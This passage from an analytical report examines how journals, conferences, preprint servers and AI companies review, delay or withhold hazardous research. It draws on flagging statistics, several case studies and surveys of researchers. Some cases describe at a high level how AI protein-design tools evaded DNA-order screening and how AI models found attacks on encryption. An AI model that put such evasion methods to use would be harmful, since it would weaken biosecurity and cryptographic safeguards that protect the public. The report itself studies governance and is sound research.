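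| Where and when | Field and ground | Submissions | Flagged | Refusals and conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals, after 2003 | Life sciences, misuse | 16,000 (a sample) | 3 (0.02%) | No refusals or redactions by 2023 | Rappert; Gordon and colleagues |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | Life sciences, misuse | 74,000 | 28 (0.04%) | None refused | Rappert |
| Wellcome Trust, to 2006 | Medical grants, misuse | Not given | 3 | None judged a concern on balance | Rappert |
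| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Medical grants, misuse | Not given | 2 | Both refused on scientific merit | Rappert |
| NeurIPS 2020 | Machine learning, ethics | Not given | 13 sent to ethics reviewers | 4 refused, 7 conditional | *Institutionalising Ethics in AI* |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | Machine learning, ethics | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 1 refused, 8 conditional | Bengio and colleagues |
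| NAACL 2021, main track | Language technology, ethics | 1,797 | 143 (8%) | Not given | NAACL |
| NeurIPS 2022 | Machine learning, ethics | 10,858 | 474 (4.37%) | 4 recommended for refusal or conditions in the datasets track | NeurIPS; Luccioni and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2023 | Machine learning, ethics | 13,321 | 502 (3.77%) | Not given | NeurIPS |
| ICLR 2023 | Machine learning, ethics | Not given | 190 | 5 conditional, none refused on ethics alone | ICLR |
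| NeurIPS 2024 | Machine learning, ethics | 17,491 | 958 (5.48%) | Not given | NeurIPS |
| ACL 2024 | Language technology, ethics | Not given | 391 | 4 recommended for refusal | ACL |
| ICLR 2026 | Machine learning, ethics | 19,525 | 1,100 (5.6%) | Not given | *Governing AI Research*; ICLR |

In these figures, machine-learning papers are flagged roughly a hundred times as often as biology papers. One conference reviewer can flag a paper for any of several kinds of concern by ticking a box, whereas the biology publishers counted only possible misuse, so the difference does not show that machine learning is more dangerous.

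### How many flags concern misuse

The closest NeurIPS comes to a misuse category is "inappropriate potential applications and impact". Reviewers chose it for 52 main-track papers in 2021, 47 in 2022 and 76 in 2023, which is between 0.4% and 0.7% of submissions each year. The 2022 figure is probably too low because of the blank flags. (The conference's own table puts the 2023 papers at 21% of flagged papers, but it divides by the previous year's total. The correct share is 19%.)

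This category is a poor match for hazard review. It includes human rights concerns, such as a government using face recognition as its developers intended, and some actual misuse cases may be counted under "privacy and security". Bengio and colleagues list a few problems a hazard reviewer would recognize, including models that could generate fake text, faces or voices for disinformation, and attacks on publicly deployed systems whose operators had not been properly warned. They do not give the subject of the one paper the main track rejected, so the published totals cannot show whether NeurIPS has ever rejected a paper because it would help someone cause serious harm.

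ACL's chairs named attacks on language models as one of three prominent themes in 2024, alongside how researchers build datasets and whether language models suit sensitive applications. They recommended responsible disclosure, which includes warning the affected companies before publication. CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall* (2025), a secondhand account posted on a forum, describes a session where ICLR's organizers discussed flags for "potential for misuse" and for attack methods with no mitigation. The largest group, 38 cases, concerned the legality of data. The post gives no number for misuse.

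Conference rules can also steer misuse cases away from ethics reviewers. In 2023 ICLR's program chairs kept papers about models with potential "ethical biases" out of ethics review unless somebody had deployed the technology or the harm was immediate. A text generator that scammers might adopt next year would meet neither condition. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) tell reviewers for the language conferences that a dataset on a sensitive topic such as misinformation does not automatically need a full ethics review, even if its possible dual use "might raise eyebrows". This advice is reasonable, since most such datasets are harmless and reviewers had been flagging far too much. They write that a huge majority of flags came with no justification. But the advice gives reviewers no criteria for identifying the few datasets that are dangerous.

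### What ethics reviewers can change

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS can influence decisions on papers, but the technical program committee remains the "sole decision-making process", according to the conference's call for volunteers (NeurIPS, 2026). Ethics reviewers describe the risks and suggest ways for authors to reduce them. In rare cases, the committee may reject a paper that has grossly violated the conference's code of ethics. In past cases, the conference gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Under the conference's instructions for ethics reviewers, a paper does not have to resolve an ethical risk completely.

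The phrase "grossly violated" fits misconduct better than hazard. Even if the filter team had obtained every approval, warned every company and written a careful section on risks, its working inputs would be just as useful to an attacker. An ethics reviewer could still recommend removing them, and the program committee could make their removal a condition of acceptance.

Conditions of this kind seem to work, at least in the tiny 2021 sample, where all eight papers were eventually accepted. Advice without a condition seems much less effective. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* identified 2,498 flagged ICLR submissions, 1,857 of which had been withdrawn or rejected. The researchers found later public versions of 446 of those 1,857 papers and compared each with the original. In 217, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In 153, they had mainly changed the wording,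 for example by adding a paragraph on possible harms. The other 76, or 17%, had new methods or procedures.

The 17% should include the redactions and access limits that a hazard reviewer would ask for, because the researchers counted restrictions on data or code as a change of procedure, but it also includes new consent forms and extra experiments. The sample leaves out papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors had the most reason to comply, and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect. A change that followed a flag may also have had another cause. The finding is good evidence that authors rarely redo their research once the reviewers who objected no longer have power over the paper, but weaker evidence of what authors do while acceptance is still at stake.

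### Preprint servers

By the time a conference reviewer asks for a redaction, the paper may already be on a preprint server, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Most machine-learning preprints go to arXiv. Volunteer moderators with expertise in each subject check that a submission is scholarly work and belongs in its category, but they aren't expected to referee it or assess how somebody might misuse it.

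The main preprint server for biology is bioRxiv. *Preprinting Microbiology* (Schloss, 2017) described a basic screen there that removed offensive or unscientific submissions, after which a preprint typically appeared in about 24 hours. Schloss wanted preprint servers to add checks for dual-use research like those at microbiology journals. Today staff and outside scientists at bioRxiv and its sister server for medicine, medRxiv, also look for material that could endanger public health. This check covers both hazards and false or premature medical claims that could lead patients to harm themselves.

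Musunuri and colleagues argue that preprints remove a late safeguard. Suppose the filter team posts its paper in May and submits it to a conference the same week. In July an ethics reviewer asks the team to take out the working inputs. The team posts a new version without them, but arXiv keeps the old one available, and anyone who wanted the inputs has had two months to download them. The conference can still withhold its endorsement, which has some value because papers in prestigious venues get more attention, but this doesn't affect people who have already read the paper.

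Since a few servers host most life-sciences preprints, Musunuri and colleagues suggest that screening there could be an efficient way to find risky papers. They would start by asking authors to declare whether anyone had reviewed the work for dual-use risks. A declaration would take a minute and might prompt a few authors to think again. A real assessment would be much slower, and researchers use preprints because they are fast. Schloss gives an example of a fast preprint that better informed people about a biological threat. In February 2015 a journal published a study reporting anthrax and plague bacteria in the New York subway. In April, three months before the journal published a critique and a correction, a preprint showed that the data contained no evidence of anthrax. If the server had held back every paper mentioning anthrax, the scare would have lasted longer.

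A rejected author could also post the paper on a personal website, so a server's refusal would mainly stop careless authors, though they may well be the majority.

### Two readings of the low counts

Rappert's explanation of why reviewers in the life sciences find so little begins with the fact that they judge one paper at a time. Most papers add only a little to earlier work, so a paper's defenders can usually point to an earlier result that already suggested the same danger. In 2005, for instance, one paper gave the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu virus and another described reconstructing the virus. Both came at the end of a long line of funded and published research. A funder could have considered years earlier whether to support that research at all, but the journals could only judge the last step.

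Reviewers also tend to share the authors' training and assumptions. Many scientists are unaware that others could misuse their work, and under most procedures the scientist who wants to do a project is the first to judge it. Few reviewers know who might want to use a paper for harm or what those people are capable of. Biological attacks have been rare, so there is little experience to learn from. Rappert calls this a state of "ignorance", in which reviewers lack both the information and an agreed method for assessing it.

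Finally, benefits are easier to state than risks. People generally assume that research will do some good eventually, whereas anyone who fears harm has to provide evidence for it. A danger can even count in a paper's favour, because defenders learn what to prepare for. Rappert adds that no organized group consistently pressed for restrictions. Some of the strongest warnings about damage to science came from security experts.

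Alternatively, reviewers may find few dangerous papers because there are few. Two studies reported by Holtcamp offer some support for this. In both, investigators at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) deliberately searched for dangerous research, unlike an editor who happens to notice it. In the first, they read 3,444 annual progress summaries and flagged 2.9% as having dual-use potential. In the second, they read 734 research registrations and at first thought that 1.6%, or about 12, might be dual-use research of concern (DURC). After a closer look, they decided that nobody could readily use any of that work to harm the public.

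However, the first study's flagging rate is more than 70 times Nature Publishing Group's. The two groups read different material, and the NIH investigators may have had a lower threshold for flagging it, but a gap that large suggests that the number of flags depends heavily on how hard people look. The NIH investigators were also scientists, so if Rappert is right about shared assumptions, those assumptions could explain their final zero as well as the journals' zeros.

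Rappert also argues against the rival reading by pointing to American spending on biodefence research, which rose by billions of dollars after 2001. Much of the money paid for the kind of work that ought to raise concern, yet reviewers still flagged almost nothing. This is suggestive, but a study of a dangerous organism can easily produce a harmless paper.

The counts cannot show how many hazardous papers publishers received, and such papers could be rare and still matter a great deal. If 1 biology paper in 10,000 were too dangerous to publish, Nature Publishing Group would have received about seven in those four years. A publisher that missed all seven would report zero refusals, as would one that had received none.

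Rereading papers that nobody flagged would be more informative. The NeurIPS organizers did a rough version of this in 2021 by searching submissions for keywords late in the process. They found unflagged papers that used datasets withdrawn for ethical reasons, and others on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. So reviewers were certainly missing some ethical problems. Two independent committees that read the same papers also mostly flagged different ones. Neither result shows that anyone missed a serious hazard. Even rereading would miss some hazards. Holtcamp recalls a botany student's 1943 thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner, which military researchers later used to develop the defoliant Agent Orange. The thesis did not mention warfare, and a reviewer would have had no obvious reason to stop it.

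### Papers that never enter the counts

The figures also leave out authors who censor themselves. In a 2007 survey of American scientists that Rappert cites, nearly one in six said they had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism. The changes included whom they worked with, how they communicated the results, and whether they did the work at all. Only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and people who worried about the subject were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be much lower. Even if it were 1 in 100, these scientists would far outnumber the papers that journals flagged.

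The botulinum case shows how such a decision goes uncounted. According to Rappert, the scientists themselves decided to withhold the toxin's sequence, consulted several government agencies, and then obtained the journal's agreement. It is one of the clearest redactions in the life sciences, but in a table of refusals it would count as an ordinary accepted paper.

Some authors withdraw their papers during review. At NeurIPS in 2021, authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions. The gap was wider at ACL in 2024, where authors went ahead with 19 of the 24 papers in which the ethics committee had found minor issues, but only 7 of the 26 in which it had found serious ones. Ethics may not be the reason, because careless papers often have weak science too, and the authors may have taken their work to another conference. But if even a few gave up because of the ethics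 review, it stopped papers that no conference recorded as refused.

The counts also omit papers that an organization withholds after its own hazard review. These papers never reach a conference, and nobody outside the organization can add them to a total.

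## Case reports of papers delayed, cut or blocked at AI companies

Few cases of AI companies delaying, cutting or blocking papers are publicly known. They usually come to light because a company announces that it has held something back or an employee talks to a reporter. Some cases are supported by dates and documents, but others are known only from journalists' anonymous sources.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, with a paper that explained how the model worked and how well it performed. The company also released a small version with about a twelfth as many parameters as the full model. It withheld the full model, the training code and the collection of web pages used for training, though no journal or government had asked it to. OpenAI said it did so because people might use the model to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online,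 or automate spam and phishing.

Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model on November 5, almost nine months after the announcement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners did during that time. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the generated text on a 10-point scale. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Most of the gain had therefore come with the August version, which was already public, and this weakened the case for withholding the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized the full model's text about 95% of the time, but did not consider it accurate enough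 to rely on alone.

OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full GPT-2 model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-2's successor, describes what staff found when they monitored forums where people discuss fraud, malware and disinformation. They saw a good deal of discussion about misusing GPT-2 in spring 2019, but fewer experiments after that and no successful use. The discussion also rose and fell with press coverage.

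Much of the press coverage was about OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-2, so its caution may have drawn attackers' attention to language models, which a reviewer worried about attention hazards would want to avoid. The absence of misuse is also hard to interpret. The delay may have prevented harm, or people may have misused the model where OpenAI wasn't looking. But GPT-2 was probably just too clumsy to be useful to criminals, since there was no visible surge in misuse after the full release in November either.

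OpenAI only partly controlled how long the delay lasted. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. That month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, released their own full-size version, about ten weeks before OpenAI released its own. Connor Leahy, then a student and later Conjecture's chief executive, also tried to replicate GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but decided against it after talking to OpenAI.

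### Microsoft's protein paper

Companies that make custom DNA screen each order for dangerous genes, such as those for toxins. In 2023 Microsoft scientists found that AI protein-design tools could get past this screening. The tools rewrote a toxin's sequence so that the screening software no longer flagged it, but kept the protein's predicted shape and so perhaps its effect.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through four screening programs, some of which missed a large share. The team warned the software's makers and the US government before telling the public. After the makers updated their programs, the programs caught an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team never made the variants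 in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous.

*Science* published the paper in October 2025, about two years after the discovery. Only part of that time was a safety embargo. The team already had results from the updated software by December 2024, when it posted a preprint, and ordinary peer review could account for much of the rest.

The authors and the journal left the most sensitive data and code out of the public paper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds this material in tiers by hazard level, and its experts vet the people who request it. American advisers had recommended much the same arrangement during the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers, but no authority was willing to do the vetting then. This time, vetting was in place by the time the paper appeared, so outside researchers had a way to check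 the work.

The circumstances were unusually favourable. A handful of software makers could fix most of the problem, and the delay probably did little harm to Microsoft's business because the company does not sell made-to-order DNA. The case is good evidence that managed access can work for a hazardous paper, but weaker evidence that a company would accept it if it did serious harm to its business.

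### Attacks on encryption found by AI models

In 2026, Anthropic decided how much of three sets of cryptography findings to publish based on how close each came to threatening systems in use.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any working system. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, Anthropic had shown the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers in June and coordinated the release with them. They therefore had weeks to check the mathematics before HAWK was publicly withdrawn, 17 hours after the announcement. The delay was ordinary responsible disclosure, and it mainly benefited the designers because nobody depended on HAWK.

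The four papers of November 30 were about lattice cryptography, which governments have already begun to adopt. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the encryption is secure as long as certain problems about the grid are hard to solve. Two NIST standards meant to withstand future quantum computers, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices with a repeating structure to make the standards efficient. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

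CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, explains why this matters in theory and not yet in practice. Each of these lattices consists of several components of size n. For a fixed number of components, the attack takes about

n^(c × log n)

steps, where c is a constant. Written as a power of two, the exponent grows with the square of log n. If n doubles from 256 to 512, the square goes from 64 to 81, so the exponent rises by about a quarter. The exponent of an attack that takes exponential time would double. Larger components therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed. But the standards get stronger by adding components and keep n at 256, and the attack's fixed costs are enormous. Even 2^1000 operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Older attacks are much cheaper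 and still hopeless, so the algorithm gives an attacker no uplift today.

### What outsiders checked before the lattice papers appeared

Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16, two weeks before publication. Several of the cryptographers belonged to CIRG. They used AI models to make the attack as efficient as they could, then estimated the resources it would need against the NIST standards. They advised organizations to keep adopting the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support, and urged NIST to standardize more alternatives.

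The correctness of the proofs is a separate matter from their danger, and CIRG did not say that it had verified them. According to Otto, Anthropic published the papers so that outside researchers could check the work.

It is also unclear whether anyone checked Anthropic's negative result. The company told CIRG that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers. CIRG attributed this statement to Anthropic and did not say it had confirmed it. CIRG also asked AI companies to share what they had tried and which systems had resisted attack, which outsiders would need to judge a negative result. NIST (2026) announced on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It gave no date for the assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether NIST finished it before the papers came out.

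CIRG did not describe any power to stop publication. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) describes it as a panel of 21 people serving in a personal capacity and mentions no formal authority. An Anthropic engineer announced the group but said it was independent of the company. Anthropic itself seems to have decided to publish, after consulting experts who could advise but not overrule it.

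CIRG was also a little more worried than Anthropic, which had concluded from its own tests that the method could not become a real-world threat. CIRG thought it reasonable to expect the method to improve soon, but left open whether the improvements would reduce the resources needed to break real systems.

The account of the two weeks between comes mainly from Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) reports his account, but it is an AI-written summary of another outlet's report and should be treated with some caution. According to Drake, Anthropic moved the release from November 25 to 27 because of Thanksgiving, and then to November 30. The summary gives no reason for the second delay. It also says that reviewers received a package with about 26 results. Only four papers appeared, but this does not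 show that Anthropic held any results back, because a single paper can contain many results.

Drake recalled that the estimated number of operations needed for the attack fell from about 2^10,000 to about 2^1,000 before publication. If that is right, a few weeks of work cut the exponent by nine-tenths, which is a good reason to take CIRG's expectation of further improvement seriously.

Drake also blamed that weekend's online rumours on a review circle that was too large and used Slack, an ordinary workplace chat service. Conjecture's arithmetic about secrets supports him. If about 20 people receive the results and each is 95% reliable, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.95^20, or 36%. The lattice papers did not break the encryption people used, but the leak itself did damage because many people heard that an AI company had broken it.

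### The cryptography findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

On December 2, American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The Financial Times named OpenAI and Anthropic the next day, and the companies confirmed the report on December 5 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

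In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not regard the weaknesses as an immediate threat to the public. The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, where Ollie Whitehouse agreed with that assessment but called the discovery new and valid.

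This is the clearest known case of an AI company withholding a result because it is dangerous, but the companies named no reviewers and did not say whether the government had asked for secrecy or only agreed to it. Keeping the dates secret might deny attackers a clue about how much work the discovery took, but it also keeps rivals from learning how quickly the companies' unreleased models are improving, so the motive could have been partly commercial.

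The delay will help only if defenders move faster than other discoverers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. A June 2026 executive order gives American agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. The secret seems unlikely to last until 2030, because two companies have already found such weaknesses separately, and they pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones. Secrecy about the method also can do little to protect data that spies have already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later.

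In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) objected to how little the public had been told. NIST had named no algorithms, and the experts who knew more were, as Soghoian understood it, sworn to secrecy. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda guessed, from the algorithms the NSA had told people to remove, that there was an attack on a common type of elliptic-curve encryption. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard something similar from a source. A former NSA official urged calm. Soghoian feared that organizations would panic and rush to replace their encryption, at great cost and with a risk of taking important systems down.

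This complaint is mostly about the name of the affected system, not the method for attacking it. Naming the system would help its operators decide what to replace first. It would also show anyone with a powerful model where to look, so the companies had a real reason to withhold the name. But once the NSA had published a list of algorithms to remove, attackers could make the same inference as Valsorda, and withholding it mainly hurt operators who did not follow such discussions.

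### Google's sensitive-topics review and the Gebru paper

Hazard played little or no part in the best-known disputes over papers at Google. In December 2020, Reuters revealed the company's "sensitive topics" review and described the review of one paper about content recommendation systems like YouTube's. A draft raised concerns that such systems can spread disinformation and increase political polarization. A senior manager told the authors to take great care to strike a positive tone, and they removed all references to Google products. The published version said instead that the systems can promote accurate information and diverse content.

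Reuters had seen the draft and some of the correspondence, so the evidence for this case is firmer than an employee's recollection. None of the changes made the paper less useful to a criminal. A hazard reviewer would have had no reason to object to the draft, although it might have embarrassed Google.

In November 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's team on the ethics of AI, to withdraw a paper or take the Google employees' names off it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which she wrote with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington, reviewed the drawbacks of large language models, including their energy use, the biases in their training data and their ability to mislead readers. Google was building such models into its search engine.

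Gebru set conditions for staying at Google and asked who had reviewed the paper. Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru maintains that she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline, although review needed two weeks, and that reviewers had then found that it ignored relevant work, such as research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's supporters answered that Google's internal reviewers did not normally judge how well a paper covered the literature. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had only checked his own papers for sensitive material.

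If Le Roux's experience was typical, Google held this paper to an unusual standard, and the obvious explanation is its subject. The scholarly criticisms may still have been sincere. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and it appeared in March 2021 despite Google's review. The dispute brought it far more readers than it would otherwise have had.

### Google DeepMind's tougher vetting

The Financial Times story of April 2025 about Google DeepMind focused more on a change in the rules than on particular papers. It relied on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Besides the six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, researchers needed several approvals before publishing, as *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) also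 reported. Slashdot quotes one researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. Google researchers published that network design in 2017, and most language models still use it.

The scientists said the embargo was for competitive reasons. Nobody quoted in these accounts attributed it to concern about the pace of AI, although someone with that concern, as Conjecture had, would want to withhold the same papers.

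ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked papers that contained sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that made Google's models look bad. The article says DeepMind also blocked papers on the weaknesses of competitors' models because it did not want to appear "hostile", a motive that some other summaries omit. That reason is diplomatic rather than safety-related, though a hazard reviewer should see a paper that shows how to exploit a rival's chatbot.

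DeepMind told the Financial Times that it remained committed to advancing research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said that it published them after giving the affected companies a chance to fix the flaws. The denial and the allegation could both be true if managers stopped one paper on a competitor's flaws and cleared many others. Outsiders cannot check this without a title or a draft.

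### Reports about Meta and OpenAI

Even less is known about Meta. In autumn 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company had begun to require an extra review of papers from FAIR, its fundamental AI research laboratory, which had been known for publishing freely. The change upset some staff, reportedly including Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who left the company soon afterwards.

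The report did not identify a paper that the new review had stopped. It is also unclear whether Meta added the review to protect its secrets, for safety, or for both reasons. Meta had just spent heavily on a new laboratory to build more powerful models, which gave it more to hide from competitors. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had also written that summer that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made public.

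The accusations about economic research at OpenAI are more specific, but they still do not include an example of a blocked manuscript. WIRED reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left the company after telling colleagues that their team was under pressure to advocate for the company. Other people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings of economic harm, such as job losses. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was itself putting the technology into the world. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had widened the scope of its economic research.

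Kwon's argument is a reason to do more work, but not to withhold a finding. But Cunningham complained of pressure on a team over many months. Such pressure may lead economists to choose safer questions, so that managers never have to block a paper.

### Comparing the cases

The table lists 12 entries. Some concern a single paper, while others concern a rule or practice that may have affected many.

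| Case | What changed | Reason given or reported | How outsiders know | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI held the full model for almost nine months | Misuse | OpenAI announced it | Hazard |
| Microsoft protein paper, 2023–2025 | Delay, then managed access to data and code | Misuse | The published paper | Hazard |
| HAWK attack, 2026 | Release waited for some weeks | Disclosure to the scheme's authors | qtonicquantum | Hazard, though slight |
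| Lattice papers, 2026 | Two weeks of outside checks, no known cuts | Possible effect on encryption standards | CIRG and Otto | Hazard |
| Weaknesses in deployed cryptography, 2026 | Companies withheld methods and dates | Misuse | Government warning, press, then the companies | Hazard |
| Google recommendation paper, 2020 | Authors softened the tone and cut product names | Tone | Documents that Reuters saw | Reputation |
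| Gebru paper, 2020 | Google demanded withdrawal, but the paper appeared | Scholarly quality | Public statements from both sides | Unclear |
| DeepMind "strategic" papers, 2025 | Six-month embargo | Competition | Unnamed scientists | Business |
| DeepMind comparisons unflattering to Gemini, 2025 | Reportedly blocked | Google's image | Unnamed scientists | Reputation |
| DeepMind work on rivals' flaws, 2025 | Reportedly blocked, which a person close to the company denied | Fear of seeming hostile | Unnamed scientists | Unclear |
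| Papers from Meta's FAIR, 2025 | Extra review | Not stated | Unnamed sources | Unclear |
| OpenAI economic research, 2025 | Reported reluctance to publish | Bad news about jobs, according to critics | A departing economist and unnamed sources | Unclear |

Hazard was the main ground in five cases and business or reputation in three. Four cannot be classified with confidence. Of those four, misuse is a plausible ground only for the work on rivals' flaws and perhaps for the papers from FAIR. The totals depend on how the cases are divided. For example, counting DeepMind's rules as one case would give ten cases instead of twelve.

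The hazard cases and the business and reputation cases differ more clearly in what reviewers changed than in their totals. In the hazard cases, companies mostly published an explanation of the problem and withheld, at least for a time, the material that would let somebody exploit it. The cryptographic weaknesses are the exception. In the business and reputation cases, companies usually removed the finding itself or the criticism. This difference fits the purposes of the two kinds of review, since an attacker needs working details but a single sentence can embarrass a company.

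### Which cases become public

These 12 cases are not a fair sample of what AI companies do to papers. If a manager tells a team not to submit a paper and the team agrees, no one outside the company has anything to report, and if the company cuts a paragraph before submission, the paper still looks complete to its readers.

Employees are also more likely to talk about papers blocked as embarrassing than papers blocked as hazardous. They may feel a public duty to reveal a finding they believe the company buried, but complaining about a paper that was too dangerous to publish would spread the danger. Suppose a company blocks 50 papers as hazardous and 10 as embarrassing. If 2% of the hazardous papers and 30% of the embarrassing ones come to light, outsiders will hear of one hazardous paper and three embarrassing ones, even though the company blocked five times as many papers for hazard.

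Companies' own announcements distort the picture in the other direction. OpenAI said publicly that it was withholding GPT-2 because the model was dangerous, which made the company look responsible and the model look impressive. No company in the table volunteered that it had stopped a paper for making its product look bad. Such cases become public almost entirely through journalists and unhappy staff, and few firms get as much press attention as Google and OpenAI.

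Rumours are an unreliable guide to what AI companies have left unpublished. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks that much of the early talk of secret attacks on encryption came from misreading the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were almost certainly holding back at least one major discovery. The companies did turn out to have unpublished findings, but people who believed the rumours could not have known which were true.

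The publicly known hazard cases are probably not typical of hazard cases. In four of the five, the company had to tell outsiders so that they could check something, repair software or replace encryption. A company has no such reason to disclose a dangerous result that nobody can defend against. The known cases may therefore make hazards look easier to fix than they are, and they include few, if any, of the papers that a careful reviewer would most want to keep secret.

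## Surveys and interviews on how researchers respond to review

Surveys and interviews can reach researchers whose disputes with reviewers never became public, and researchers who have never had a dispute. However, most of these studies cover harm from research in general, and few cover hazard review.

### Support for review in principle

The most direct evidence comes from Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2 model at the time, so many respondents had probably followed a public argument about whether to restrict publication.

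Zhang and colleagues defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing work that might do harm. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to affect decisions, such as whether to leave out part of the research. Of the 373 respondents, 59% agreed that machine-learning institutions should practise such review, even given the time it would take researchers, though only 20% agreed strongly. About a third disagreed, and the rest did not know.

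The respondents endorsed something milder than many of the policies organizations have since written. Under this definition, the authors take part in the discussion and nobody outside the team has a veto, so a researcher could support it and still object to a committee that can overrule the authors. The question also covered every ethical implication of a paper, not just misuse.

Eighty-four percent of respondents said researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. The average answer for trained models still favored sharing, falling between "researchers are encouraged to share" and "researchers need a very strong reason not to share". Even so, reviewers would probably meet less resistance if they asked the filter team to hold back code or working inputs than if they cut the explanation of the method.

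The sample may overstate support for review. People who knew more about AI safety, or wanted the field to prioritise it more, were more likely to favour review and may also have been more willing to fill in the survey. Company researchers may be underrepresented too, since 80% of respondents worked in academia, compared with 68% of a sample of non-respondents.

Zhang and colleagues also asked how far respondents trusted various organizations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Technology companies averaged 0.98 and non-governmental scientific organizations 2.12. These ratings suggest that researchers would accept an unwelcome review decision more readily from a scientific society than from their employer, although the question was not about reviewing papers.

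### Later surveys

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora et al., 2023) reports a spring 2022 survey of language-technology researchers about dual use, which it defines as the malicious reuse of work made without harmful intent. Of the 48 people who completed the survey, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, 31.8% said they did nothing. The most common precaution, reported by 22.7%, was choosing tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support they got from their institution.

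With so few respondents, 31.8% is only about 15 people. Kaffee and colleagues recruited them through Twitter, mailing lists and Reddit, and another 208 people started the survey without finishing it. Those who finished were presumably more interested in misuse than other researchers, so it is more striking that so many took no precautions.

A much larger survey covers worries about AI but not precautions in research. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,260 usable responses collected in summer 2024, about 77% of them from people at universities or research organizations. Malicious use was the most common answer when respondents were asked for their single biggest worry about AI, but it accounted for only 10.6% of answers. People who worry about malicious use may or may not want a committee to review their own papers, so this finding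 cannot show whether support for review has changed since 2019. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a review of survey research on AI, found that such studies are hard to compare because they have so little continuity.

### Who bears the costs of a delay

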